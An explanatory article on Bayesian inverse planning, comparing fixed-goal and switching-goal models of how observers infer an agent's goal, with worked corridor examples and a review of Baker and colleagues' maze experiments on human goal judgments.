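# Bayesian inverse planning models of agents who switch goals

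## Inferring a fixed goal from observed actions

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's goal from its actions. The observer assumes that agents plan more or less sensibly, and asks which goal would have made the observed actions sensible. Psychologists use the method to model how people interpret one another's behaviour, and engineers use it in software to infer a user's goal. The simplest version assumes that the agent keeps one goal throughout. Agents often change goals, which makes the inference harder.

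Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) open *Action understanding as inverse planning* with an everyday example of inferring goals from actions. A woman walking down a street pauses, turns, and starts running the other way. She may be moving erratically towards the place she was heading for all along. She may have changed her mind about where to go. Or she may have finished a planned errand that the onlooker missed, such as posting a letter, and now be hurrying on to the next thing. Only the change of mind is a goal switch, in which a new goal replaces the old one. Her movements could be identical in all three cases, so the observer has to rely on assumptions about how people plan to tell them apart.

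### Planning in a small maze

Baker and colleagues express those assumptions as a Markov decision problem (MDP), a standard formalism for choosing a sequence of actions. A simple example is a maze made of one corridor, eleven squares long, with door A at the west end, door B at the east end, and an agent on the middle square, five steps from either door.

The state consists of the agent's position and the layout of walls and doors. The agent can step west, step east, or stay put. A transition rule gives the state that follows each action, and in this corridor every action has its intended effect. Every action costs 1, including staying put, so that delay is penalized. The goal is a state in which the costs stop. An agent that wants to reach door A at the lowest total cost will therefore take the shortest route there.

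The mazes in Baker and colleagues' first two experiments are 17-by-9 grids with a wall in the middle. The agent can stay put or move in any of the eight compass directions, and a diagonal step costs √2 because it is √2 times as long as a straight one. The formalism also applies outside mazes. In golf, the state includes the ball's position, each stroke costs 1, and transitions are uncertain because a difficult shot may land almost anywhere.

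The model assumes that the agent knows the layout, so the observer does not have to infer its beliefs. It also assumes that the observer knows the agent's costs. Nobody told the participants in the experiments the cost of each step the dot took. Baker and colleagues argue that people already have this kind of knowledge, but concede that this should be tested directly.

### Choosing actions with some noise

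If agents always took the best action, inference would be brittle. A single step away from door A would rule out A for good, however many steps towards it came before. So the model lets the agent choose the best action only with some probability, by what is known as the softmax rule:

P(a | s, g) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; g))

Here Q(s, a; g) is the value of taking action a in state s when the goal is g. It equals minus the expected total cost from that point until the agent reaches g. The exponential turns each value into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum of the weights gives probabilities. The determinism parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action for its goal.

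Suppose the agent in the corridor wants door A. If it steps west, the whole trip costs 5. If it first stays put, the trip costs 6. If it first steps east, the trip costs 7, because it has to walk back again. The rule then gives these probabilities:

| Action, when the goal is A | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step west, towards A | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Stay put | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Step east, away from A | 0.19 | 0.02 |

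At β = 0 the agent is equally likely to take each of the three actions. At β = 0.5 it prefers the right direction but takes it only about half the time. At β = 2 it goes the wrong way about once in sixty steps.

These figures rest on the simplifying assumption that the agent will walk straight to the door after its one noisy step. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) defines its values in this way, as the estimated cost of the best plan after the action. In the original model, described in the appendix to Baker's thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2012), each value is the expected cost under the noisy policy itself, which includes the cost of the agent's own future slips. This definition is circular because the values and the choice probabilities depend on each other, so the model uses value iteration, which updates both repeatedly until they stop changing. The exact probabilities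 come out differently, but the reasoning is the same.

β multiplies a cost, so its size can't be interpreted without knowing the units of that cost. *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) sets β = 0.5 in advance, in a game where each movement costs 3 points. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026), which concerns software that shares control of a cursor with its user, uses β = 10, calibrated on 1,968 cursor paths with known targets. The cost in that system depends partly on the angle between the user's input and the best direction to the target. The two values therefore don't show that cursor users are twenty times as reliable as players of the game.

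### From actions back to goals

The softmax rule runs forwards, from a goal to probable actions. Bayes' rule turns it round:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) · P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent has moved. It also defines the hypothesis set, the goals that the observer considers possible. In the corridor, these are doors A and B, and each starts at 0.5 because the observer has no reason to favour either. The other term on the right is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with a given goal would have acted as this one did. To compute it, the observer solves one MDP for each goal in the set.

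Now the agent takes one step west. With β = 2, that step has probability 0.87 if the goal is A and 0.016 if the goal is B. Multiplying each by the prior of 0.5 and dividing by the total gives A a posterior probability of 0.98. With β = 0.5, the two likelihoods are 0.51 and 0.19, and the same step raises the probability of A only to 0.73.

The calculation is quicker with the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under one goal than under another. In this corridor the ratio is exp(2β), because a step in the wrong direction makes the trip two units longer than a step in the right one. A step west is therefore about 55 times more probable under A than under B when β = 2, and 2.7 times when β = 0.5. Each step multiplies the odds by its ratio, so an observer who takes agents to be noisy (β = 0.5) needs four steps in the same direction to become as confident as an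 observer who takes them to be reliable (β = 2) becomes after one.

### What happens when the agent turns round

The fixed-goal model, which Baker and colleagues label M1, applies this update with a single goal for the whole sequence. The likelihood of a path under goal g is the product of the probabilities of all its steps under that same g:

P(g | actions) ∝ P(g) · P(a₁ | s₁, g) · P(a₂ | s₂, g) · … · P(aₙ | sₙ, g)

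In this example, the woman from the street is in the corridor. She takes three steps west, then turns and heads east. The table gives the model's probability that her goal is door A.

| Movements so far | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps west | 0.95 | 0.99999 |
| … then one step east | 0.88 | 0.9997 |
| … two steps east | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| … three steps east | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| … four steps east | 0.27 | 0.02 |

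In the fixed-goal model, each step east cancels the evidence from one of her earlier steps west. At either setting of β, the odds therefore return to even only when she reaches her starting point, and door B becomes more probable only after she passes it. Most onlookers would have decided well before then that she was no longer heading for door A. Changing β alters how far the odds are from even along the way, but not the point at which door B overtakes door A.

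The fixed-goal formula cannot represent an agent who pursues A at first and then switches to B. It has to treat the agent's steps east as mistakes if the goal is A, or the steps west as mistakes if the goal is B, and β is the only parameter that can make such mistakes more probable.

This is why paths with turns lower the estimate of β. For an agent with goal A, the path of three steps west and two steps east has a probability of about 0.0045 at β = 0.5 and about 0.00016 at β = 2, so the noisier agent is about 27 times more likely to take it. But the lower β also makes every path without a turn less probable. Five steps straight to door A have a probability of 0.49 at β = 2 and only 0.03 at β = 0.5. Baker and colleagues describe the same trade-off, noting that a high β fits shortest paths very well and noisy ones very badly, while a low β fits most paths tolerably but none closely.

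The two values of β in these tables come from their results in fitting the models to people's judgments about a moving agent's current goal. The fixed-goal model did best at β = 0.5, and a model that allows the goal to change did best at β = 2. The lower value results from assuming a fixed goal and isn't evidence that people expect others to make many mistakes. If the goal can change, far fewer steps need to count as mistakes, so the estimate of β is higher.

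Changing β does little to improve M1's fit. Baker reports searching values from 0.5 to 5, so the best fit for M1, 0.5, is at the edge of the grid, and a lower value might have fit better. But *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier version of the study, found that the correlation between M1 and people's ratings stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 for every β it tested from 0.25 to 4.

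A maze from the 2009 experiments shows this slowness in a less artificial setting than a corridor. Goal A is in the upper right corner, goal B is in the lower right, and a wall with a gap in it stands between them and the agent. The agent walks around the top of the wall instead of through the gap, which makes sense if the goal is A but wastes steps if it is B, so evidence for A builds up. After passing the wall, the agent steps clearly towards B. People switched their answer to B at once, but the fixed-goal model, even at its best setting, still gave A the higher probability. The model weights early steps as heavily as the latest one, and many of the earlier steps were evidence against B.

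The fixed-goal model is still reasonable when the goal doesn't change. A person who moves a cursor to a button usually wants that button throughout. The shared-control system mentioned above, from *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also uses the M1 formula, multiplying the likelihoods of all the user's inputs since the start. This is a weakness only when the user changes target halfway, because the new movements then have to outweigh all the old ones before the system's best guess switches to the new target.

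### Where the idea came from

The idea that people explain behaviour by assuming it is rational is much older than the mathematical models. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave it its best-known form in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which argues that we predict what others will do by assuming they have beliefs and desires and act sensibly on both. In 1995, the psychologists Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Biró proposed a simpler version, the teleological stance, which leaves out beliefs and relates only an action, a goal and the physical surroundings. The corridor and maze models formalise this version.

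As evidence, they showed one group of infants a circle that repeatedly jumped over an obstacle to reach another object. They then moved the obstacle out of the way. The infants looked longer when the circle kept to its old curved path than when it went straight, as though the detour now surprised them. Infants who had seen the same jumps with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both paths.

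Computer scientists were meanwhile working on plan recognition, the problem of identifying someone's plan from part of its execution. Early systems, such as the one Kautz and Allen published in 1986, used logic and had no good way of handling uncertainty. Probabilistic successors in the 1990s applied Bayes' rule, but their designers had to supply the probability of each action under each plan by hand or estimate it from a large record of past behaviour. Neither method helps much when the layout of the environment changes, for example when someone moves a wall. An inverse planning model contains a planner, so it recalculates the probabilities for the new layout. Plan recognition later adopted much the same principle. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) traces the cost-based approach of Ramirez and Geffner (2010) to an assumption of rationality, under which actions close to an optimal plan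 for a goal count as evidence for that goal.

Inverse planning is most closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell formulated in 2000. Inverse reinforcement learning aims to recover the reward function that an agent is maximising from a record of its actions. Inverse planning is narrower because it replaces the arbitrary reward function with a short list of goals of the kind people naturally attribute to one another, such as reaching an object.

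*Bayesian models of human action understanding*, a 2005 conference paper by Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, first combined these ideas. They objected that Gergely and Csibra's account was purely deductive, whereas people's confidence in a goal comes in degrees and grows with the evidence. To show this, they had sixteen observers watch a cartoon mouse run to a piece of cheese from different starting points. In one condition, the mouse always passed through the same unmarked spot. The observers at first expected it to run straight to the cheese from a new starting point, but with each further run they grew more confident that it would pass through the spot. The Bayesian model reproduced this gradual shift.

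That paper already opens with the woman who turns round in the street, and offers more explanations for her: she has realised that she is going the wrong way, changed her mind, remembered something she left behind, or seen someone she would rather avoid. Baker and colleagues then assume, "for simplicity", that the agent draws a single goal and keeps it, so their model cannot represent a change of mind.

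## A model in which the goal can change

In 2007, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe dropped the assumption of a single goal, which the conference paper two years earlier had made "for simplicity". Their switching-goal model, M2, keeps the mazes, costs and softmax rule of the fixed-goal model and adds one parameter, the switch probability γ. This is the probability that the agent redraws its goal after each action.

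### The goal as a hidden state

M2 is a hidden Markov model, a standard tool for modeling processes whose state cannot be observed directly but has observable effects. Here the hidden state is the agent's goal, and the observable effects are its actions. "Markov" means that the next goal depends only on the current one, not on earlier goals or how long the agent has held the current one.

According to the model, a path comes about as follows. The agent draws a goal from the prior and takes one action, which it chooses by the softmax rule for that goal. With probability 1 − γ it then keeps the goal. With probability γ it draws again from the same prior, and the draw may return the goal it already had. It takes its next action with whatever goal it now has, and so on to the end of the path. Baker writes the rule for the goal in the appendix to his thesis as

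P(gₜ₊₁ = i | gₜ = j) = (1 − γ) · 1[i = j] + γ · θ(i)

Here gₜ is the goal behind action t, and θ(i) is the prior probability of goal i, usually the same for every goal. The bracket 1[i = j] equals 1 if i and j are the same goal and 0 otherwise. The first term therefore covers an agent that keeps its goal, and the second covers an agent that draws a goal again.

γ is larger than the chance that the goal changes, because a draw can return the old goal. With two equally likely goals and γ = 0.2, the agent draws again after one action in five on average, and half of those draws give it the goal it already had. Its chance of switching goals is therefore 0.1 per action. With K equally likely goals, the chance of a change is γ(K − 1)/K.

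In the 2007 paper, Baker and colleagues instead define γ as the chance of switching to a different goal, and divide it equally among the other goals. The two rules describe the same behaviour once the values are converted. With three goals, γ = 0.3 in the thesis corresponds to γ = 0.2 in the 2007 paper. Anyone comparing the papers also has to watch the labels, because in the 2007 paper M3 is the changing-goal model and M2 is the subgoal model. From here on, γ has the same meaning as in the thesis.

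The rule makes two simplifications. First, the agent plans each step as though it will never change its goal, so it doesn't hedge by, for instance, waiting halfway between two doors. The observer therefore still solves only one MDP per goal, as in the fixed-goal model, and brings in γ afterwards. Second, γ is constant, so the agent is as likely to give up a goal one step from the door as at the start, whereas real switch rates vary with circumstances.

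### Updating belief while the agent moves

An observer who allows for goal changes has far more explanations to consider. For seven actions and two goals, there are two explanations under the fixed-goal model and 2⁷ = 128 under M2, one for each sequence of goals.

Fortunately the observer doesn't have to list them. Since the next goal depends only on the present one, a running belief about the present goal contains everything from the past that is still useful. Keeping that belief up to date is called filtering. Let bₜ(g) be the probability that goal g was behind action t, given all the actions up to and including that one. Each new action then calls for two calculations. The observer first allows for a switch:

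pₜ(g) = (1 − γ) · bₜ₋₁(g) + γ · θ(g)

and then weighs the new action:

bₜ(g) ∝ P(aₜ | sₜ, g) · pₜ(g)

pₜ(g) is the observer's belief just before seeing action t. It is a mixture of the previous belief, which applies if the agent has kept its goal, and the prior, which applies if the agent has drawn a new one. For the first action there is no previous belief, so p₁ is the prior. The second line is Bayes' rule, as in the fixed-goal model.

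### Five steps one way and two back

In a simple example with two goals, A and B, an agent steps towards its current goal with probability 0.8 and towards the other with probability 0.2, so each step has a likelihood ratio of 4. (In the corridor, where the ratio is exp(2β), this means β is about 0.7.) With γ = 0.2, the agent has a 0.1 chance of switching to the other goal after each step. The agent takes five steps towards A and then two towards B.

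| Step | Direction | Fixed-goal model, odds on A | M2, belief in A at the time | M2, belief in A in hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | towards A | 4 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 2 | towards A | 16 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 3 | towards A | 64 to 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | towards A | 256 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 5 | towards A | 1024 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| 6 | towards B | 256 to 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| 7 | towards B | 64 to 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

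The fourth column comes from filtering. After step 5 the observer's belief in A is 0.964. To allow for a switch, the observer multiplies that by 0.8 and adds 0.2 times the prior of 0.5, which gives 0.871. The agent then steps towards B. The weight for A is 0.2 × 0.871 = 0.174 and the weight for B is 0.8 × 0.129 = 0.103, so the new belief in A is its share of the total, 0.63.

After a single step towards B, M2 still assigns a higher probability to A, because a slip is more likely than a switch. An agent that wanted A at step 5 keeps that goal but steps towards B by mistake with probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. It changes its goal to B and steps towards it with probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A second step towards B reverses the order. Two slips in a row have a probability of 0.032, while a switch followed by two correct steps has a probability of 0.058, because the calculation includes the low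 probability of a switch only once but the low probability of a slip at each wrong step.

In the fixed-goal model, any step away from the agent's goal can only be a slip. After step 5, the odds are 1024 to 1 in favour of A, and the model favours B only after the agent has taken six steps towards B.

The observer can also use filtering to forecast the agent's next step. After step 7 the belief in A is 0.27, which rises to 0.32 after allowing for another switch, so the next step will go towards A with probability 0.39. Forecasts further ahead drift back towards the prior, because the agent may have drawn a new goal by then. Over the long run, only the distribution from which the agent draws its goals, θ, persists in this model. To predict an agent's behaviour on a new occasion, Baker's model therefore estimates θ from the agent's earlier paths, whereas the fixed-goal model would estimate one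 lasting goal.

### Judging an earlier moment in hindsight

An observer who has watched the whole path can estimate the agent's goal at an earlier point from actions both before and after it. This is called smoothing. If someone walks into a kitchen and comes out with a glass of water, the glass is evidence of why they went in.

Smoothing combines the filtered belief with a second quantity, rₜ(g), the probability of all the actions after t if the goal at t was g:

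P(gₜ = g | all actions) ∝ bₜ(g) · rₜ(g)

The observer computes r backwards from the end of the path. After the last action there is nothing left to explain, so r is 1 for every goal. For each earlier step,

rₜ(g) = Σ P(gₜ₊₁ = h | gₜ = g) · P(aₜ₊₁ | sₜ₊₁, h) · rₜ₊₁(h)

where the sum runs over every goal h that the agent could have had at the following step. The first factor is the chance of going from g to h, the second is the chance that an agent with goal h would have taken the next action, and the third covers everything after that. This combination of a forward and a backward pass is the forward–backward algorithm, which statisticians use for hidden Markov models of every kind.

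In the example, the backward pass starts with step 7, the final step, which goes towards B. That step had a probability of 0.26 if the goal at step 6 was A and 0.74 if it was B. The filtered belief at step 6 was 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. Multiplying 0.63 by 0.26 and 0.37 by 0.74, then dividing the first product by the sum of the two, lowers the belief in A to 0.37.

The last column of the table gives the result for every step. Belief in A is 0.84 at step 5 and 0.37 at step 6, which places the switch between them. An observer at the time would have taken step 6 for a probable slip, but in hindsight it looks more like the first step of a new plan. Hindsight also lowers belief in A at step 5, because the agent might already have switched goals by then and stepped towards A by mistake. It raises belief in A at each of the first three steps, because more steps towards A followed.

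The same calculation can compare whole sequences of goals. Of the 128 possible sequences, the most probable is A for five steps and then B for two, with a probability of 0.44. The next most probable is A for all seven steps, with a probability of 0.24. The evidence for a switch is fairly good but far from conclusive, because it rests on two steps by an agent that goes the wrong way a fifth of the time.

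Baker and colleagues use filtering to model judgments people make while an agent is still moving, and smoothing to model judgments about an earlier moment on a finished path. The distinction would be pointless in the fixed-goal model, because if the goal never changes, the observer's final conclusion holds for every earlier step. In this example, the odds would be 64 to 1 for A at all seven steps.

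### Why old evidence fades

M2 recovers quickly because it allows for a switch before each action. However strong the evidence for A has been, the formula adds γ · θ(B) to the probability of B. With γ = 0.2 and two goals, B therefore starts each step with a probability of at least 0.1, and the odds on A are at most 9 to 1. In the fixed-goal model, the probability of B can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

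The floor matters most on long paths. If the agent took fifty steps towards A instead of five, the belief in A would still level off at 0.96, and two steps towards B would then lower it to 0.28, almost the same as in the five-step example. The fixed-goal model would need fifty-one steps towards B before it rated B more probable than A.

Evidence also loses weight when nothing contradicts it. Suppose the agent disappears behind a screen after step 5. With each unseen step, the observer's belief in A moves a fifth of the way back towards the prior. It falls from 0.96 to 0.87, then 0.80, then 0.74, and reaches 0.55 after ten steps. Steps that are equally likely under both goals have the same effect. This is sensible if goals do change, since a sighting from ten steps ago is evidence about a goal the agent may no longer have. *Rats adopt the optimal timescale for evidence integration in a dynamic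 environment* (2018), which derives a similar filter for rats listening to clicks on two sides, points out that the observer doesn't know how far back the evidence is still informative, because the changes are hidden.

The same mathematics appears in research on perception. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derive the best way to decide which of two sources is currently producing a stream of noisy signals when the source can change without warning. Their model is M2's filter for two equally likely goals, rewritten in terms of log odds (the logarithm of the odds) because separate pieces of evidence add up on that scale. The filter discounts past evidence in two ways. While the observer is unsure, a roughly constant fraction of the log odds, 1 − γ, carries over from one step to the next. Once the observer is confident, the log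 odds carried over approach a ceiling, so further evidence for the same source hardly changes the belief that goes into the next step.

Glaze and colleagues tested whether both features are needed to explain people's choices. On each trial, they showed 48 people a star and asked which of two triangles had produced it. The triangle producing the stars changed without warning. The full filter matched choices better than a version with only the steady leak for 34 of the 48 people, and better than a version with only the ceiling for 34. But its advantage over the ceiling-only version was small, and in simulations this task separated those two versions poorly. The evidence is therefore stronger for the ceiling than for the exact form of the leak.

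Baker and colleagues call this property of M2 an adaptive forgetting factor. While the agent keeps going towards A, the earlier steps continue to support the belief that A is the goal, and one stray step isn't enough to overturn it. The earlier steps lose most of their influence when new steps are hard to explain without a switch. An observer who only ever considered the last five steps would instead discard evidence on a fixed schedule.

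### What happens at low and high values of γ

At γ = 0 the agent never draws a new goal, the first calculation leaves the belief unchanged, and M2 becomes the fixed-goal model. At γ = 1 the agent draws a new goal after every action. The first calculation then replaces the previous belief with the prior, so only the latest movement counts and M2 becomes the last-step heuristic, H. Smoothing adds nothing at γ = 1, because other movements carry no information about the goal behind the present one.

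The next table gives the belief in A for the agent from the example, with a third step towards B added.

| γ | After five steps towards A | … then one towards B | … two towards B | … three towards B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (M1) | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | 0.996 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 1 (H) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

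Even a very small γ makes a large difference. When γ is 0.02, the agent has only a 1 in 100 chance of switching goals after each step, yet after five steps towards A, three steps towards B are enough to make B the more probable goal.

Other psychologists had suggested that people recognise intentions from momentary cues in a movement, such as how fast the distance between two objects is changing. Baker expressed this idea as H, a limiting case of M2, so that he could compare the two directly. H uses the same planner as the other models but applies it only to the agent's last movement, ignoring the rest of the path. It therefore differs from a rule that picks whichever object the agent is facing, because a step away from door A still counts as evidence for A if the only way to A leads around a wall. On a straight walk to a single target, H and M2 give similar answers because every step points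 to the same goal.

A high γ causes errors when the goal has not changed. At γ = 0.6, a single stray step makes B the more probable goal. Suppose the agent wants A throughout and steps the wrong way a fifth of the time. H then wrongly gives B the higher probability 20% of the time, and M2 with γ = 0.2 does so about 9% of the time. The fixed-goal model's error rate falls towards zero as the path gets longer. A high γ also limits how sure the observer can be. At γ = 0.2, the belief in A never rises above 0.96, so an observer who needed 99% certainty before acting would never act, even if every step pointed to A.

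People face the same trade-off. In another experiment by Glaze and colleagues, 13 people watched a cloud of moving dots whose direction reversed at hidden moments, and reported the direction at the end. The direction reversed about once every ten seconds in one session and twice a second in the other. When the motion was weak and the last reversal had happened less than 0.3 seconds before the end, people were right in 7% of trials in the slow session and 40% in the fast one. When the direction had been steady for longer than that, they were right in 84% of trials in the slow session and 70% in the fast one. People noticed changes sooner when they had learned to expect them, but were worse at recognising that nothing had changed. With strong motion the differences almost disappeared, because people could judge the direction after a moment's viewing.

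Letting γ fall as the path gets longer reduces the penalty for allowing for switches that never happen. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) set the chance of a fresh draw after step t at 1/(t + 1), which is 1/2 after the first step and about 0.02 after the fiftieth. If the agent keeps its goal, the model gives the path a probability at most t + 1 times lower than a fixed-goal model does, whereas under a constant γ the penalty keeps multiplying with every step. However, a falling γ also lowers the floor on each goal's probability, so the model is slower to detect a change late in a long path than one near the start.

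They asked whether an observer should regard a moving object as an agent or as a device that merely reacts to whatever is in front of it. In one of their grid worlds, a triangle heads for one balloon but turns away to another before reaching it. They scored each explanation by its negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the path is under that explanation, so lower is better. An agent that could switch goals scored 30.3, a reactive device 64.5, and an agent with a fixed goal 92.1. An observer who assumed that agents never switch goals would therefore have concluded that the triangle wasn't an agent. The researchers designed this one path to contain a switch, so it doesn't show how often the assumption matters. On their other paths, allowing for switches made little difference.

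The fading of old evidence also makes people's behaviour harder to interpret. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* (2024), people predicted random events whose probability never changed, yet their predictions still shifted towards recent outcomes. A common explanation is that people expect the world to change even when it doesn't, which amounts to using too high a γ. The paper proposes instead that precise beliefs take mental effort, and that people who limit this effort gradually forget old observations, whether or not they expect anything to change. An observer who gives extra weight to an agent's latest steps may therefore believe that the agent can change its goal, or may remember the earlier steps poorly.

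## How people judge goals when an agent changes course

In the maze experiments that Baker and colleagues published in 2009, the moving agent left a trail, so its whole path stayed on the screen. Poor memory is therefore unlikely to explain much of why people gave the latest steps more weight than the earlier ones. In the first experiment, people judged the agent's goal while it was still on its way. In the second, they watched a longer stretch of the path and then judged what the goal had been at an earlier moment.

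### Rating the goal of a moving agent

Sixteen people from MIT's volunteer pool took part in the first experiment. They were told that scientists had filmed an intelligent alien species, that the aliens could go through gaps in walls but not through the walls, and that each video showed a different alien moving towards a goal.

Every maze had three possible goals. A was always in the upper right corner and B in the lower right, while C had four possible positions. A wall rose from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap in it. For each path, the researchers chose a destination and, if the wall had a gap, whether the agent would go through it or around the top. Four positions for C, three destinations and three combinations of wall and route gave 36 conditions. Each animation paused at one of several points along a path, before the agent had reached any goal. Many paths began the same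 way, so the researchers removed duplicate animations, which left 99. They showed the animations with the earliest pauses first, so that people wouldn't judge the start of a path after seeing how it continued.

At each pause, participants picked the most likely goal. They then rated the other two relative to it on a nine-point scale that ran from "equally likely" through "half as likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each person's three ratings to add up to 1 so that they could be compared with the models' probabilities. They then averaged the rescaled ratings over the 16 people.

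This averaging limits what the data can show about any one observer. An average of 0.6 for goal A could mean everyone leaned slightly towards A, or some people were sure of A and others of B. The models describe one observer's graded belief, but the experiment compares them with a group average.

### The same path with and without a gap

The path described earlier, on which the agent goes round the top of the wall and then turns towards B, is most informative when compared with a case in which the agent makes the same movements but the wall is solid.

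With a solid wall, every route to A or B goes over the top, so the early steps are equally sensible for both goals. People gave A and B similar ratings until the agent had passed the wall. With a gap in the wall, people rated B clearly lower by the seventh step, because an agent that wanted B could have taken the shortcut and this one hadn't. The movements were the same in both mazes, so people must have been comparing the path with one that the agent could have taken instead. Inverse planning predicts this, because the probability of a step depends on how long the alternative routes would have been.

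By the tenth step, the agent's latest movements fitted A and B equally well, yet people still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. At the eleventh step the agent moved clearly towards B, and people immediately changed their answer to B. M2, the switching-goal model, did the same. Under M2, the agent had probably headed for A or C at first and had now switched to B.

People reacted similarly to the opposite path, on which the agent went through the gap and then turned up towards A. Before the turn they rated B the most likely goal and A about half as likely, and afterwards they favoured A. When the researchers moved C so that the shortest route to it also led through the gap, C's rating rose and the ratings of A and B fell. The agent's steps up to that point were the same, but C now explained them well too.

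### How closely each model matched people's ratings

Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the predictions of M1, M2, H and a fourth model, M3. In M3, the agent may visit a subgoal on the way to a fixed final goal. They measured the match by correlation, where 1 means a model's predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to people's ratings.

M2 and M3 each have an extra parameter, which could give them an unfair advantage. The researchers therefore used bootstrap cross-validation, which fits a model to randomly resampled data and scores it on the data left out. A parameter that only captures chance patterns in the resampled data doesn't improve the score.

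| Model | Goal at the moment (Experiment 1) | Earlier goal in hindsight (Experiment 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| H, last step only | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| M2, switching goal | 0.97 | 0.95 |

In the first experiment, M2 did significantly better than M1 and M3 (p < 0.0001 for each). Its lead over H was narrow but also significant (p = 0.032). Based on the squared correlations, M2 leaves about 6% of the variation in the ratings unexplained, compared with 8% for H and 33% for M1. M1, the fixed-goal model, plainly does not fit these judgments. The overall correlations make a less obvious case against H, which has no memory but did almost as well as M2.

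### Why the tenth and eleventh steps separate M2 from H

The totals are close because most of the animations don't distinguish between the four models, which give similar answers whenever an agent walks straight to one goal.

Baker and colleagues looked separately at steps 10 and 11 in the mazes with a gap to find out where the models differ. These trials included all of H's largest errors and most of M1's and M3's. At step 10, the agent's latest movement didn't distinguish A from B, but the whole path did, because the agent had either used the gap or avoided it.

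A simplified version of the path shows why only M2 gets both steps right. Suppose there are two goals, A and B. The agent takes three steps round the wall, each twice as probable under A as under B. It then takes three steps that are equally probable under both goals, and one that is four times as probable under B as under A. The table gives the probability of A.

| Movements so far | M1 | M2 with γ = 0.25 | H |
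| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three steps round the wall | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| … then three ambiguous steps | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| … then one step towards B | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

After the ambiguous steps, H gives the detour no weight and rates the goals equally. M1 still gives it full weight, so one step towards B isn't enough to make B more probable than A. M2 gives it reduced weight, which leaves A a little under twice as probable as B, close to people's judgments at step 10. A single clear step towards B then reverses the order.

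People rated A above B at step 10, as M1, M2 and M3 predicted but H did not. On some paths step 11 was also ambiguous, and people still favoured A. On the path that turned towards B, they switched to favouring B, as M2 and H predicted. M3 predicted only a weak shift towards B, and M1 predicted that people would still favour A.

The evidence against H is stronger than a difference of 0.01 suggests, because H fails on the trials where memory should matter. The size of the difference depends largely on how many such trials the researchers included. H would have done worse in an experiment with more ambiguous steps, and as well as M2 in one with only direct paths. The overall correlations therefore can't show how much people rely on earlier movements in everyday life, where someone's latest movement may be ambiguous much more or less often than in these mazes.

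### Judging an earlier goal in hindsight

The second experiment used another 16 people from the same pool and 95 animations based on the same paths. Participants saw each path up to the point where it had last paused in the first experiment. A red cross then marked an earlier point, and they rated which goal the alien "had in mind" there.

Any model with a constant goal fails at this task, because whatever it infers about the goal from the whole path applies to every earlier step. M3 has the same problem as M1. A subgoal can explain why the agent took a roundabout route, but not why the agent's final goal should differ between step 3 and step 11.

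In hindsight, M1 gives A a probability of 0.67 at every step of the simplified path above. M2 combines the steps before and after each point, and gives A 0.76 at the end of the detour, 0.40 after the ambiguous steps and 0.28 after the turn. H gives 0.67, 0.50 and 0.20 at these three points, the same as it did at the time.

People's ratings became more certain nearer the end of the path and moved toward the goal that the final steps suggested. M1 and M3 could reproduce differences between paths but not these changes within a path, so their correlations fell to 0.57 and 0.58, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.44). M2 again fit the ratings significantly better than H (p = 0.017), and by a wider margin than before. It left about 10% of the variation unexplained, compared with 17% for H. The researchers had dropped step 10 from this experiment to save time, so M2's larger lead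 did not depend on the trials on which H had done so badly at first.

The size of M3's failure is less certain than the models' ranking. In the 2007 conference version of the study, Baker and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.78 between M3, the subgoal model, and the retrospective ratings. This was well above the later 0.58, presumably because they had set the model up differently, but still far below the switching-goal model's 0.95.

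That version also reports a correlation of 0.89 between the average ratings people gave in hindsight and those the first group gave at the same points without knowing what came next. So hindsight changed people's judgments, but not drastically. M2 predicted the hindsight ratings better than the first group's ratings did, which is some evidence that people used the later steps in roughly the way smoothing requires.

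### What the fitted parameters mean

M2 fit best with β = 2.0 and γ = 0.25 in the first experiment, and with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.65 in the second. Taken literally, these values mean that people looking back assumed a much noisier agent that reconsidered its goal much more often.

Baker and colleagues offer several explanations. The instructions for the second experiment said that the scientists were "not sure how the aliens decide where to go", which may have suggested that the aliens behaved erratically. Judging a past moment may also be harder, which would make people less sure of their answers and reduce the effect of the aliens' movements on their ratings. And asking about the goal at an earlier moment may have encouraged people to think that goals change. The two experiments had different instructions, tasks and participants, so the data don't distinguish between these explanations.

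Lower confidence alone can't explain the lower β. If people had moved every rating the same fraction of the way towards an even split between the goals, the correlation with any model would have stayed the same, because that kind of rescaling doesn't affect correlation. The uncertainty must have affected some points more than others to change which value of β fits best.

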